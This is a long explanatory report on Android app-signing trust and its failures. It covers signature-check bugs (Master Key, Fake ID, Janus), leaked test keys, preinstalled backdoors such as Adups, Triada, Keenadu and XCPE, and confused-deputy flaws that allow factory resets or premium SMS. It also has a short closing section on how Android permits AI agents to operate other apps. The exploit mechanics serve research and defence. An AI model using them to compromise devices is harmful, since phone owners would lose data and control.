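Malware that had joined a system UID before the phone received the restriction would stay there. An early version of the code removed such apps at the next restart. Fan's *prevent previously installed apps from being uninstalled on reboots* reproduced the removal with a test app and limited the rule to new installations. This makes sense for a company whose management software would otherwise be removed from its phones after an upgrade, but Android can't distinguish that software from malware signed with the same key.

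The signature allowlist also covers only the system package's own permissions, so the malware could still use the platform's certificate to get `READ_RUNS` and the running records.

Under the Android 15 rules, an attacker has to impersonate a particular app that the maker trusts, whereas previously any app name worked. This is an improvement because the attacker now has to know which apps are on each model. But the rules came two years after the leak became public, and the phones most exposed to a leaked key are often too old to receive Android 15.

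### Bugs in the signature check

An attacker doesn't need a signing key if Android checks one file and runs another. In July 2013 the security firm Bluebox announced such a bug, which it called the Master Key. An Android app is a ZIP archive, which can contain two files with the same name. Android's signature check examined one, but the system ran the code in the other. An attacker could take an app signed by a device maker, add malicious code under a duplicate name and keep the maker's valid signature.

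Much as with a stolen platform key, an altered app could have system privileges if the original had them. The bug had been in Android since version 1.6. It was simpler to fix than a stolen key because the makers' keys were still secret. Google changed Android to reject archives containing duplicate file names, which protected phones that received the patch from this attack.

Bluebox announced another bug, Fake ID, in 2014. A certificate can name another certificate's owner as its issuer, and the software that reads it is supposed to verify the issuer's signature. Android compared the names but did not verify the signature. An attacker could therefore make a certificate that falsely named Adobe as its issuer and attach Adobe's real, public certificate to it.

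This mattered because older versions of Android allowed Adobe's Flash plugin to run inside other apps, and recognised it by looking for Adobe's certificate anywhere in the chain. Malware with the false chain could get into those apps and read their data. The usual check for signature permissions was stricter. It required the two apps' full sets of certificates to match, and the attacker's own certificate prevented a match. Google fixed the bug by making Android verify the signature at each step of the chain. Key rotation, added later, depends on the same kind of verification.

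In 2017 Guardsquare, a company that makes app protection software, disclosed a bug called Janus. Android reads a ZIP archive from the end, where its table of contents is, but reads a file of program code from the beginning. An attacker could put malicious code in front of a signed app's archive. The signature check passed because it read the archive, which was unchanged, but the part of Android that runs apps executed the code at the front. Phones would accept the altered file as an update to the original app.

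Google's patch made Android reject archives with extra data at the front. The v2 signing scheme in Android 7.0 already prevented the attack because it protects the whole file, whereas v1 checks the files inside the archive one by one. But many developers had not switched to v2. Before the release of v3, XDA Developers checked the signatures of popular apps and found that Instagram and Snapchat still used only v1. *Android APK signature scheme v3*, an article on the history of the schemes, points out that v2 protects an app only if the developer uses it correctly and the phone's software is recent enough to check it.

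Even under v2, data can still be added to a small part of the file, the block that holds the signatures. Google Play uses this block to attach its own signature after the developer has signed the app. This doesn't make the Janus attack possible again, because v2 still covers the program code and the rest of the archive.

### Keys that were never secret

The last case, CVE-2023-45779, involved published test keys rather than a stolen key or a faulty check. Android's public source code includes these signing keys so that engineers can build test versions without making their own. Anyone can download the private keys, so manufacturers are supposed to replace them before selling a device.

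In early 2024, Meta's Red Team X, a group that looks for security flaws in products Meta relies on, reported that devices from Asus, Fairphone, Lenovo, Microsoft, Nokia, Nothing and Vivo had APEX modules still signed with publicly available test keys. APEX modules are packages that allow a maker to update low-level parts of Android without replacing the whole system image. An attacker could sign a replacement module with the same test key, and the device would accept it as a genuine update to its operating system.

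An ordinary app could not exploit this flaw alone. The attacker needed a computer connected to the unlocked phone, or an app that already had permission to install packages. That makes the flaw less dangerous than the 2022 leak for most people, but a replaced module gives an attacker deeper control than most apps have.

The makers fixed it by signing the modules with private keys and sending out system updates, which Google required from the December 2023 security patch level. Red Team X blamed the makers, but also unclear documentation and gaps in Android's compatibility tests. This mistake is easy to test for because the public keys are known in advance. A program can search a system image for them before the device goes on sale, though it can't detect whether someone has secretly copied a private key.

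## Who put the preinstalled apps there, and what did they do with their access?

A company can get privileged permissions for its app by asking a device maker to preinstall it and add it to the privileged allowlist. Carriers, chip makers, social networks, advertising firms and criminals have all got software onto phones through such arrangements. The maker approves the system image as a whole, but other companies wrote much of the code in it, and the maker may know little about what that code does.

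### Many authors in one system image

A phone maker starts from the published Android code and adds its own apps. The company that supplies the phone's main chip, such as MediaTek or Qualcomm, provides software to run the chip and sometimes a few apps. A carrier that plans to sell the phone may want its own apps on it. Online services and advertising firms make deals with the maker to include theirs. Another company may write the app that delivers system updates.

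Smaller brands often do even less of the work themselves. They can buy finished devices from an original design manufacturer, which builds devices for other companies to sell under their own names. Gamba, Rashed and colleagues note in *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (2019) that a brand without Google's certification can still offer Google's apps if it hires a certified design manufacturer.

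A partner may supply a finished app, signed with the partner's key or the maker's. It may also supply a library, ready-made code that developers build into their apps. Android grants permissions to an app as a whole, so an advertising library inside a maker's app can use every permission the app has.

Gamba and colleagues found Facebook's library in 806 preinstalled apps. Judging by the certificates, Facebook signed only 98 of these, while device makers signed 293 and carriers 30. Checking the signature on any of those 293 would show the device maker's name, though Facebook wrote part of the code.

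### The apps on volunteers' phones

Preinstalled apps are hard to study because most of them aren't in any public store, and nobody can afford to buy every model of phone. Gamba and colleagues, at IMDEA Networks in Madrid and three other institutions, asked the public for help by releasing an app called Firmware Scanner on Google Play. It searched the folders that hold preinstalled software, computed a fingerprint of each file and uploaded only the files the researchers didn't already have.

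The sample contained 82,501 apps. It came from 2,748 people in 130 countries and covered 1,742 device models from 214 vendors. The researchers left out 321 phones that seemed to be rooted, meaning someone had gained full control over the system and could have changed its apps.

Only 9% of the package names were on Google Play. The rest had probably received little outside scrutiny. Among the apps missing from the store, 74% did not seem to get updates, and 41% had gone without a patch for five years or more.

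The researchers used each app's certificate to try to identify who had made it, and found 1,200 different certificates. Some led to familiar companies such as LinkedIn, Spotify and TripAdvisor. Facebook had signed 123 apps, found on 939 devices, mostly Samsung's. Users had complained that two of Facebook's packages automatically downloaded its other apps, such as Instagram.

Many certificates did not show who had signed the app. On 115 of them, the only name was "Android". Others still had placeholder words such as "company" and "department" where the developer should have entered a name, and some named Google on apps that Google had not signed. Phones from 21 brands had apps with debug certificates, which development tools create automatically for testing and which Google Play rejects.

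Android ignores these names when it compares certificates, but without reliable names a regulator or a suspicious user often can't find out who is responsible for an app that Android trusts.

### What the apps could do

Most of the apps requested few permissions, but 55 requested more than 100. One, `com.jrdcom.Elabel`, carried phone maker TCL's signature and requested 145. Its name suggests that it displays the phone's regulatory labels, which shouldn't require so many permissions. An online malware scanner classed it as malicious. A calculator on a Xiaomi phone requested the user's location.

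Makers also differed widely in what they added to the same component. The core `android` package requested 9 permissions on one Google device and over 100 on most Samsung devices.

The apps also defined 4,845 permissions of their own. Most came from device makers, often for legitimate features such as managing company phones. But these permissions can let other apps bypass Android's permission dialogs. On phones from seven vendors, preinstalled apps defined a location permission that seemed to belong to the Chinese search company Baidu. Gamba and colleagues think it could let an app learn the user's location without Android's own location permission.

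For these figures, the researchers counted the permissions that apps requested but did not check which ones the phones granted. On newer phones, the privileged allowlist may have blocked some requests.

To find out what the apps did with their access, the researchers used tools to examine the code of one version of each of 6,496 packages without running it. The analysis worked for 48% of them. The researchers looked for 36 behaviours that could harm the user or invade privacy, and about a quarter of the analysed apps had at least five. The code in 164 apps could pass on the user's contacts, and in 74 it could pass on the contents of text messages. Another 339 could make phone calls.

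An app that can make phone calls may just be the phone's dialler, so these counts include a lot of ordinary software. Traffic records from volunteers who used a second app, Lumen, gave better evidence of what the apps actually did, but covered only 1,055 of the preinstalled apps. Alphabet, Google's parent company, received connections from the most apps (566), followed by Facebook (322).

The researchers then studied 158 apps by hand. Nearly all of those that could access personal data appeared to send it to other companies. An app from Redstone, a Chinese company that delivers system updates, collected around 50 items, including the phone's location, how many calls and texts the user made, and how much they used each app. It linked this data to the device's identity and could install other software silently.

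Another app, from a well-known manufacturer, contained a list of 56 websites, mostly ones that review phones or measure their speed, and a list of 103 speed-testing apps. It blocked the sites and disabled the apps only on phones that lacked a particular signed file, so perhaps the manufacturer wanted to stop people from testing unreleased models and leaking the results.

The researchers also found samples of known malware families, mostly on cheap phones but on a few expensive ones too. They couldn't be sure that every malicious app had been there when the phone left the factory, because some malware can root a phone, copy itself into the system partition and then undo the rooting to avoid detection. They had also chosen the 158 apps for looking suspicious, so the share of bad ones among them can't be used to estimate how common bad apps are among preinstalled apps in general.

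The study establishes that a phone's maker often did not write its privileged software, and that the owner has little chance of finding out who did. When the researchers switched on six new phones they had bought from a Spanish shop, three showed no privacy policy from the maker.

### Who controls the updates

The system image can change after a device is sold, because an updater app downloads and installs new versions. In *Trouble Over-The-Air*, Blázquez, Pastrana and colleagues studied these updaters in a larger Firmware Scanner collection of 422,121 preinstalled apps from 40,165 users. They built a tool that recognises the Android functions an updater has to call. The tool could not read 37% of the apps, but it identified 2,013 updaters among the rest.

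Blázquez and colleagues attribute 43% of the updaters to third parties, 42% to the maker of the device, and the other 15% to Google. The 43% seems too high, because the categories they list under it add up to only about 30%. The difference roughly matches the 12% of updaters whose developer they couldn't identify. Even 30% is a lot for software that can replace any part of the operating system. Some phones had as many as five updaters.

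One example is an updater from Adups, a company in Shanghai. The researchers found copies of the package signed by 60 organisations. Many updaters use the shared UID `android.uid.system`, so each maker that wanted Adups' updater to run under that UID had to sign a copy with its own platform key. Android then treated the updater as part of the system because the maker had signed it, even though Adups had written it.

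Forty updaters, on at least 171 devices, were signed with Android's public test keys, which anyone can use, so their signatures didn't show who made them. Meta's researchers later found the same mistake in APEX modules. About 5% of the 1,747 devices whose update certificates were available to inspect would also accept a system update signed with a test key. One of the forty updaters belongs to PixelExperience, a version of Android made by hobbyists, so some owners had probably replaced the maker's software themselves, though that can hardly explain all the cases.

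The security company NortonLifeLock gave the researchers records showing which app had installed each package on 19.3 million devices during 2019. The customers had agreed to share this data. Twenty updaters made almost 16 million installations on 841,344 devices. Much of what they installed was unrelated to the system. Thirteen installed apps available to anyone on Google Play, including games and shopping apps. Sony's updater installed 260 different packages, some of them from Amazon, Facebook and the games publisher Gameloft.

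Seven of the twenty installed at least one unwanted or malicious app. For five of these, such apps made up less than 3% of the apps they installed, which could happen to any busy installer. An updater from the Chinese maker Qiku installed 12 apps, and 11 of them were malware, including Triada. The researchers saw this on only 77 devices, so either the operation was small or they caught only a small part of it.

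A phone maker that hires an outside company to run its updates is therefore trusting the company's future software as well as the code it tested. The company can later install something else with the same permissions, without asking the phone's owner for approval.

### Adups and Triada

In November 2016 the security firm Kryptowire reported that an updater made by Adups was sending the full text of people's messages, their contacts and their call histories to servers in China. One of the affected phones was the BLU R1 HD, a popular budget model in the United States. Gamba and colleagues later found Adups software on devices from 55 brands.

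The phone's signatures were valid because the maker had chosen to include the updater. The R1 HD also came with Google Play, which Google licenses only for certified devices, so certification had not prevented the problem. Kryptowire explained that antivirus apps had missed the updater because they treated software supplied with a phone as safe. Much like Android, they based trust on where the software came from.

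The phone makers seem to have been victims of Triada too. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, first described it in 2016 as malware that broke through Android's protections after infecting a phone. A year later it was in the firmware of new phones. *Backdoor Built into Android Firmware* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a report that Google's researchers had confirmed this, and that criminals had installed the malware before the phones left the factory.

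According to Google, the makers wanted features that Android lacked, such as face unlock. They sent their complete system image to an outside supplier, which added both the feature and Triada. The makers then shipped the result. If a maker builds and signs an image after such a change, its signature is valid despite the malware. Most of the affected phones were cheap models, and it isn't clear how many had Google's certification. Google gave the makers instructions for removing Triada, which they did through system updates.

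Triada has kept returning. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2025) cites a Kaspersky report of more than 2,600 infections in Russia during two weeks of March 2025, in the firmware of counterfeit versions of popular phones. Those phones can't have been certified, even if their boxes said they were. The shops selling them may not have known that anything was wrong.

### BADBOX 2.0 and Keenadu

In March 2025, HUMAN Security, a company that investigates online fraud, described a network of more than a million infected TV boxes, tablets and projectors, which it called BADBOX 2.0. Some arrived with the malware installed, and others downloaded it when first switched on. When Google sued the operators that July, it put the number of devices at over ten million. The devices ran open-source Android without Google's certification, a point Google emphasised. A valid signature on such a device is no reason to trust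 its software, because no outside party has tested what the manufacturer signs.

Keenadu, malware that Kaspersky announced in February 2026, is harder to blame on missing signatures or tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the infected tablet firmware had valid digital signatures in every case. Kaspersky found Keenadu in firmware dating back to August 2023 for one tablet from the Chinese brand Alldocube, and some owners had received the malware through an official update. The Hacker News could name only Alldocube, so outsiders can't tell how many of the infected models Google had certified.

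The attackers added the Keenadu malware to the firmware while it was being built. According to Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers*, they linked a malicious library into `libandroid_runtime.so`, a file that every Android app needs. From there the malware entered Zygote, the process that starts all other apps. Sophos, a security company that detected Keenadu on devices, explains that every app on an infected tablet therefore runs with a copy of the malware inside it.

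Android's permission checks don't stop Keenadu, because it can make requests from inside an app that already has the permission it needs, such as access to the user's location.

CyberInsider reports that Alldocube's firmware still contained the backdoor even in releases made after the company publicly acknowledged a malware problem. Kaspersky inferred from the firmware's signatures that the criminals had probably reached the development process, because breaking into the update server alone would have let them replace the files but not sign them.

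The Record's *New backdoor found in Android tablets* reported that Kaspersky first counted about 13,700 users affected by Keenadu. By the end of October 2026, the malware was on more than 220,000 devices, according to Help Net Security's *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (2026). The attackers mostly used the devices to generate fake clicks on advertisements. The versions Kaspersky examined waited about two and a half months before doing anything, which is longer than most tests of a new device last.

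Kaspersky also says it now detects preinstalled malware on more than 2.5 times as many devices each month as a year ago. Some of that increase may come from better detection, and Kaspersky sells protection against such malware. But others are finding new cases too. In October 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described a campaign called Midnight Mimosa. It ran mainly on low-cost devices that came with the malware preinstalled, according to Townsend (2026) in *Pre-Baked Firmware Malware Hits Budget Android Devices in 150+ Countries*.

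Cybernews' *Preinstalled Android malware detections more than double in a year* lists three ways Kaspersky thinks such malware gets into firmware. A contractor may deliver infected software to an unsuspecting brand, a manufacturer may unknowingly build in an infected component, or a manufacturer may add the malware on purpose.

### A certified maker that built the backdoor itself

Videostrong Technology, a Chinese manufacturer certified by Google, made Android TV boxes under its own brands and for others. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (November 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group says with "high confidence" that Videostrong deliberately built a backdoor called XCPE into its products and sold access to criminals. The botnet included more than 1.3 million boxes.

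The criminals used the boxes to fake advertising views and to route other people's internet traffic through the owners' home connections. They could also take screenshots, enter keystrokes and install apps.

XCPE ran under `android.uid.system`, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*. So unless Videostrong had tampered with the signature check, the platform key's rightful owner had used it to sign the backdoor, and Android correctly recognised the backdoor as the maker's software.

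The backdoor switched off Google's Play Protect scanner before installing other apps. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) adds that it erased the records of what the user had agreed to. A permission dialog would not have helped the owners of these boxes.

Some of these boxes had Google's certification. Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* reports that the security firm Synthient found the malware already on a certified company's Mecool box from the previous year. Synthient linked about 180 other model names to the campaign.

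### Google's tests

Google's main power over device makers is that they need its certification to ship its apps, including the Play Store. Certification requires passing compatibility and security tests. Only 22% of the vendors in Gamba and colleagues' sample were certified partners, but these included the largest. Nearly 70% of the volunteers used devices made by Samsung, Huawei, LG or Motorola.

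In 2018 Google added the Build Test Suite, which scans a maker's system image for harmful preinstalled apps before the device goes on sale and again when the maker prepares an update. Google reported that in its first year the suite stopped 242 builds containing such apps, each of which could have reached thousands of people. The figure doesn't show how many infected builds passed.

Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026) reports that Videostrong disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only after the box had started for the first time. A scan of the system image would have found a program that could download other programs, which ordinary updaters can also do.

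Google has since banned Videostrong and any future subsidiaries or affiliates from making certified devices or supplying software to other certified makers. It has also changed how it reviews manufacturers and tightened firmware checks for certified TV devices. These changes should make the same trick harder. But a scan before the sale can't detect what a maker will send to the device later, and a ban works only if Google can recognise the people behind a new company.

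Another weakness of certification as a guarantee of privacy is that Google benefits from preinstalled software too. Certified phones have to include Google's own apps, which send information about the user and the device to Google's servers. A malware test won't flag this data collection, or an advertising library that a maker has included by agreement.

Gamba and colleagues suggest that device makers publish a list of every preinstalled app, with its purpose and the company responsible for it. They also suggest that a trusted authority vouch for app certificates, or that a public log record who owns them, similar to the log Chainguard proposed for signatures. The list would not have stopped Videostrong, which could have lied, but it would help in the more common case where data is collected by a legitimate company that the device's owner has never heard of.

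### What owners can remove

Owners can't uninstall apps in Android's system image in the normal way, because the image is read-only. They can disable many preinstalled apps in the settings, which hides them and stops them from running, but usually not apps that the phone needs or that the maker has protected. They can also remove an app for their own user account by typing a command on a computer, though the file stays on the phone and a factory reset brings the app back.

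This is enough for an unwanted game or a copy of Facebook, but it does little against malicious firmware. Keenadu is part of a system file that all apps use, so there is no app to disable. XCPE restored itself from a protected partition after a restart. Kaspersky calls it "technically impossible" for antivirus software or Android itself to remove malware from the system partition.

A clean update from the maker can remove preinstalled malware, as happened with Triada, if the maker is honest and still supports the device. Otherwise, the owner can try installing new firmware from a computer, although Help Net Security notes that some of these programs survive this. Synthient advised owners of the XCPE boxes to throw them away and change their Wi-Fi passwords.

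## Can other apps misuse a trusted app without its key?

An app with no permissions can sometimes get a trusted app to do something that Android would not let it do itself. This requires a preinstalled app that holds the right permission, accepts messages from other apps and does not check who sent them. It does not require the platform key or a bug in the signature check.

The preinstalled app is then a confused deputy, because it uses its permission on behalf of an app that lacks it. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues described this problem on phones and in web browsers. They did not expect developers to prevent it unprompted, because most developers are not security experts and the mistake harms the phone's owner without breaking the developer's own app.

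### From a message to a factory reset

An Android app consists of components, such as screens, background services and receivers that respond to announcements from other software. Components communicate through messages called intents, which name an action and can carry data. The developer decides which components accept intents from other apps. The developer can restrict access to such a component by requiring the sender to hold a particular permission, or by writing code that checks the sender each time. If the developer does neither, any app on the phone can use the component.

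Grace, Zhou and colleagues, in *Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones* (2012), traced such a request on the Samsung Epic 4G. The phone came with an app for erasing the user's data, which used the `MASTER_CLEAR` permission. An ordinary app could not get that permission. A reset was supposed to go like this:

1. Another system app announced that the user wanted to reset the phone.
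2. The reset app received the announcement and opened a confirmation screen.
3. When the user confirmed, the reset app started a background service, which announced that this stage was done.
4. The reset app received the second announcement and called the system function that erases the data.

The receiver in the last step was open to every app and did not check who had sent the announcement. A stranger's app could send it directly, and the phone would erase the user's data without showing the confirmation screen.

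Android correctly verified that the reset app came from Samsung, had not been altered, and held `MASTER_CLEAR`. But a certificate identifies the program that acts, not who caused it to act. Grace and colleagues assumed throughout their study that the maker's signing key was safe, and the attacker on this phone did not need it.

Samsung probably never meant other apps to send that announcement. In other cases, the developer opens a component on purpose but doesn't foresee who will use it. HTC added a service to its phones to help its other apps send text messages. Any app could start the service and supply the text and the number, including a premium number that charges the phone's owner and pays the attacker. HTC phones also let any app record from the microphone and choose the file to save the recording in.

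### Flaws on early Android phones

Felt and colleagues first counted the apps that might have the problem. They examined the 16 core apps of Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store and the 100 most popular paid ones. They considered an app at risk if it requested permissions and had a service or receiver that the manifest left unprotected. This was true of 320 of the 872 apps, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

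An app at risk can't always be attacked, so the researchers searched the core apps for routes from an open component to a protected function. They built working attacks from 15 such flaws in five apps, and the user would have seen no sign of the attacks. An app without permissions could get Settings to switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. It could also make the Desk Clock sound an alarm and vibrate the phone until the user stopped the clock's process.

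Every Android 2.2 phone had these flaws, whoever made it. The Android team confirmed and fixed several. There were probably more, because the search tool could not follow some common ways that Android code passes control between parts of an app.

Grace and colleagues built a more thorough tool, called Woodpecker, and used it on eight phones with their factory software. Woodpecker starts at each open component and follows the routes the code could take to a function that needs one of 13 sensitive permissions. It then discards routes that can't occur and those that check the caller's permission. For sending text messages, this reduced more than 8,000 possible routes on each phone to three or fewer. The researchers checked the code for the remaining routes by hand and, where they could, confirmed the flaws with a test app on a real phone.

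The table shows how many of the 13 permissions an unrelated app could use through each phone's preinstalled apps.

| Phone | Preinstalled apps | Permissions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| HTC EVO 4G | 160 | 8 |
| HTC Legend | 125 | 6 |
| HTC Wildfire S | 144 | 4 |
| Motorola Droid X | 161 | 4 |
| Samsung Epic 4G | 138 | 3 |
| Motorola Droid | 76 | 1 |
| Google Nexus One | 76 | 1 |
| Google Nexus S | 72 | 1 |

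Phones with more preinstalled apps tended to expose more permissions, but the Droid X had the most apps and exposed half as many permissions as the EVO. On Google's two phones, the only flaw was in a speech app that an unrelated app could use to delete one particular other app.

Between them, the phones exposed 11 of the 13 permissions. None exposed `INSTALL_PACKAGES`, the permission that the device maker's installer uses. The count leaves out permissions that makers invented themselves. One of these, on the EVO, let any app freeze the touchscreen and buttons until the owner took out the battery.

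Woodpecker also found apps that used permissions they had not requested, because they shared a UID with an app that had. HTC's message app on the Wildfire S could dial any number, including emergency numbers, since it shared a UID with the dialler. Grace and colleagues considered such cases on system images more an engineering defect than a real threat. They were more worried about downloaded apps, where several innocent-looking apps from one developer could pool their permissions without the user realising.

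Motorola and Google confirmed the flaws on their phones. HTC and Samsung were slow to respond, if they responded at all.

### How much the makers were to blame

Lei Wu and others at North Carolina State University, where Woodpecker was also developed, then tried to separate phone makers' mistakes from Android's own. For *The impact of vendor customizations on Android security*, they examined an older and a newer phone from each of Samsung, HTC, LG, Sony and Google. They worked out where each preinstalled app came from, which of its permissions it used and whether another app could exploit it.

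NC State's *Many Android Vulnerabilities Can Be Traced to Manufacturer Modifications* (2013) reports exploitable flaws in all ten phones. The older phones averaged 22.4 flaws and the newer ones 18.4, though some newer phones were worse than the models they followed. On average, 60% of a phone's flaws came from the maker's changes to Android.

The phone makers' changes also accounted for about 80% of the preinstalled apps, so their software had fewer of these flaws per app than the rest. The makers made their phones less safe mainly by adding so many apps.

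One of the flaws was another way to trigger a factory reset, this time on Samsung's Galaxy S3. Threatpost reported that some makers had not replied to the researchers after several months.

### FirmScope and the prepaid phones

*FIRMSCOPE* (Elsabagh, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar search on 2,017 system images from more than 100 makers, covering Android 4.0 to 9.0. Its tool uses taint analysis, which follows data through an app's code to see whether an outsider's input can reach a sensitive function. The tool found 850 different flaws, many previously unknown, among 331,342 preinstalled apps. These flaws could give an attacker extra powers, such as running commands, recording the screen or reading personal data.

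A flaw can appear on many phones or only one, so the 850 can't be turned into a rate per phone. It also can't be compared with Wu's averages, because the two tools looked for different things. FirmScope covers more makers than the earlier researchers did, who had looked at only a few.

Several of FirmScope's authors worked at Kryptowire, the firm that had exposed the Adups updater. The firm, by then renamed Quokka, returned in 2023 to prepaid phones, which it had first studied in 2018. Some of these phones cost as little as $50. Quokka's *Examining the Security of Pre-installed Software on Prepaid Android Carrier Smartphones* covers 21 models from all the major American carriers. On the phones with flaws, a downloaded app that requested one permission, or none, could gain others through the preinstalled software, though what it could gain depended on the model.

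*Still Vulnerable Out of the Box* (DEF CON, 2023), the summary of a talk on the study, says some flaws let an attacker run any command as the "system" user. This is much worse than a flaw that exposes a single function, because the attacker chooses what to do. The accompanying paper by Johnson, Elsabagh and Stavrou also covers 11 unlocked phones not sold by carriers.

Android users who check an app's permissions before installing it rely on the list being complete. Ryan Johnson says in Quokka's *Uncovering Security Vulnerabilities in Prepaid Android Smartphones* that an app's behaviour "is not truly circumscribed by the permissions that it requests". Quokka has a scanner for these flaws to promote, and it chose mostly cheap phones, so its results are weak evidence about expensive ones. They do show that makers were still shipping phones with this kind of flaw twelve years after Felt and colleagues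 described it.

A request can also pass through more than one deputy. *DEFInit*, from 2021, examines Init, the process that starts the rest of Android. Makers add their own routines to Init, and some privileged apps let other apps trigger these routines. The researchers verified 89 cases in 30 system images from six makers. In some of these cases, an app without privileges could record the screen, capture network traffic or turn off enforcement of SELinux, the rules that restrict even Android's own system processes.

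### The Showcase app on Pixel phones

A trusted app's instructions can also come from outside the phone. In August 2024 the security company iVerify described a flaw in Showcase, an app on Google's Pixel phones. The software company Smith Micro had written it for the American carrier Verizon, which used it to demonstrate phones in its shops. The app had extensive system privileges, and the phone's owner could not uninstall it.

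Showcase downloaded its settings from a single web domain over an unencrypted connection, according to *Google Pixel Devices Sold Since 2017 with Verizon-Related Android Vulnerability* (Apostol, 2024). Someone who could interfere with the connection could substitute their own settings file, and then perhaps run code on the phone or install other apps. As on the Epic 4G, the app was genuine but could not reliably verify where its instructions came from.

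iVerify warned of losses "totaling billions of dollars". Google's reply, which SC Media quotes, was that Showcase was no longer in use and that an attacker would need both the phone and its owner's password. Google had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting it.

If Google is right about the password, the flaw hardly mattered, because someone with a phone and its password can already do most of what Showcase would allow. The app was off by default, though Security Affairs' *Millions of Pixel devices can be hacked* reports several ways to switch it on, only one of which required physical access. iVerify's estimate of the damage still looks far too high for an inactive app that nobody is known to have attacked.

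Google also said that this was not a Pixel vulnerability, since another company had written the app for Verizon. This is less convincing. Google had put Showcase on the system image and kept including it in updates. Verizon required the app on the Android phones it sold, but Apostol reports that it was on Pixels sold worldwide. (Android Authority (2024) mentions only those sold through Verizon.)

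Google promised to remove the app. Google's September 2024 update removed a "third-party APK" from the Pixel 6, 7 and 8 series, the Pixel Tablet and the Pixel Fold. Google didn't name the APK, but Android Authority knew of no other app that fitted the description. The list includes no models older than the Pixel 6, although the app had been on Pixels since 2017.

Quokka describes a more dangerous example, a modified launcher (the app that displays the home screen) found on several budget phones. It can silently install, remove or replace apps, and every four hours it checks for new code to run with system privileges. Quokka calls it a backdoor, so someone may have built it to do harm. It also doesn't properly verify which server it is connecting to, so other attackers could use it too.

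### Checking who sent the request

Developers can fix most of these flaws by closing the component to other apps or by requiring the sender to have the permission that the action needs. Either fix takes little work for one component, but developers have to remember it for every component in every app, and in 2011 they mostly did not. Felt and colleagues randomly picked 50 apps with open components and found only one whose code checked callers to protect a service or receiver.

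Grace and colleagues suggested including an automatic checker with Android's development tools. Woodpecker took less than an hour to check an average phone on an ordinary computer of the time, so a phone maker could run a similar tool before each release. Someone would still have to examine the results, and Woodpecker could not analyze native code, the part of an app compiled directly for the phone's processor.

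Developers also rely on Android to block forged announcements. An app can declare certain announcements protected, so that only the system and privileged preinstalled apps may send them. But Johnson, Elsabagh and Stavrou (2020) found in *(Un)protected Broadcasts in Android 9 and 10* that Android enforced these declarations only for apps installed in one particular location. If an app installed elsewhere relied on such a declaration, a downloaded app could forge the announcements it was meant to protect.

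Even a correct check covers only the app that makes the final request. Suppose the fitness company carelessly left open a component of its coaching app that gives running records to any app that requests them. When a stranger's app requests the records, the coaching app requests them from the tracker. The tracker confirms that the coaching app holds `READ_RUNS` and sends it the records, which the coaching app then passes to the stranger's app.

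To prevent this, the tracker would need information about every app involved. Quire, an extension to Android that Felt and colleagues discuss, attaches the whole chain of callers to each message but leaves developers to check it. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* proposes that the system verify the chain instead. This requires changes deep in Android, because the system would also have to control the files and local network connections that apps can use to communicate.

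### Limiting the deputy to the requester's permissions

Felt and colleagues wanted a defence that worked even when developers were careless. In their design, IPC Inspection, a deputy that receives a message keeps only the permissions that it and the requester both have:

```
permissions of deputy, after the message
    = permissions of deputy ∩ permissions of requester
```

If an app without the Bluetooth permission sends a message to Settings, Settings can't switch Bluetooth on or off while handling it. The rule also works along a chain of apps, because each app passes on its reduced permissions with the next message. A version of Android with this change stopped all the attacks the researchers had built.

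Android would start a separate copy of the deputy for each less privileged requester so that the user could go on using the deputy normally. The extra copies would use memory and battery power. Some apps, such as a music player that keeps track of what is playing, can't run in several copies. The music player would lose permissions each time a less privileged app contacted it, and would not get them back until it closed. To avoid this, it would have to refuse all requests from such apps.

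The rule also hinders harmless requests. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, relied on a separate barcode scanner to identify bottles. The scanner already asked the user before taking a picture, so there was nothing to fix. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would still have to request camera access, even though it never used the camera itself. An app that recorded what the user listened to would need four more permissions to communicate with the music player. Of 20 apps the researchers picked at random, 11 used other apps in this way or intentionally offered them a service, and might have needed changes.

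Android could instead ask the user whenever a requester lacks a permission. Browsers did something similar in 2011 when one website embedded another. The embedded site lost its access to the user's location until the user approved it again. But asking the user would bring back the dialogs that signature permissions are supposed to avoid.

Felt and colleagues designed the rule for permissions that users grant, and it would not work well for signature permissions. No ordinary app can hold `INSTALL_PACKAGES`, so an installer limited to its requester's permissions could never install anything for a browser or an independent app store. The installer has to do things for other apps that they may not do themselves, so it must check each request, usually by asking the user.

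IPC Inspection also leaves some attacks open. A malicious reply to an app's own request could mislead the app, but IPC Inspection does not reduce the app's permissions when it receives a reply, because doing so would break too many ordinary apps. And it does not stop an app from passing on data the app obtained earlier. If the coaching app had already saved the running records, it could still give them to a stranger.

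### Granting fewer permissions

Other apps can't use a trusted app to misuse a permission it doesn't have. NC State reports that 85% of the preinstalled apps in Wu's study had permissions they did not use, so makers could have removed many of those permissions without losing any features.

This would not have stopped most of the attacks above, which worked because the deputy's own code used the permission. An app's own code can't misuse a permission it never uses, but an attacker can if they can choose what the app runs, as on some of the prepaid phones. Once nobody needs an app like Showcase, removing the whole app is safer.

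An app that loses permissions it uses must either drop features or rely on another app, as device-management vendors found with Android 15. Where these vendors now rely on the device maker's own app, their apps need fewer permissions, but the maker's app has become a deputy and must check the sender of any settings it receives.

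## How does Android decide which AI agents may operate other apps?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. To order a meal for a phone's owner, an agent must use a food delivery app, but Android's sandbox normally prevents one app from operating another. Android makes exceptions for agents that hold the right permissions. It chooses these agents much as it chooses installers and device-management apps, by checking who signed the app, whether it is on the system image, or whether it appears on a list. In Google's newest designs, Android also asks the user.

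A phone maker can also avoid most of these checks by building a partner's agent into its system. The Chinese phone maker ZTE did this in 2025 with an assistant from ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. In response, several of China's most popular apps blocked or restricted the assistant.

### How ByteDance's assistant got control of ZTE's phone

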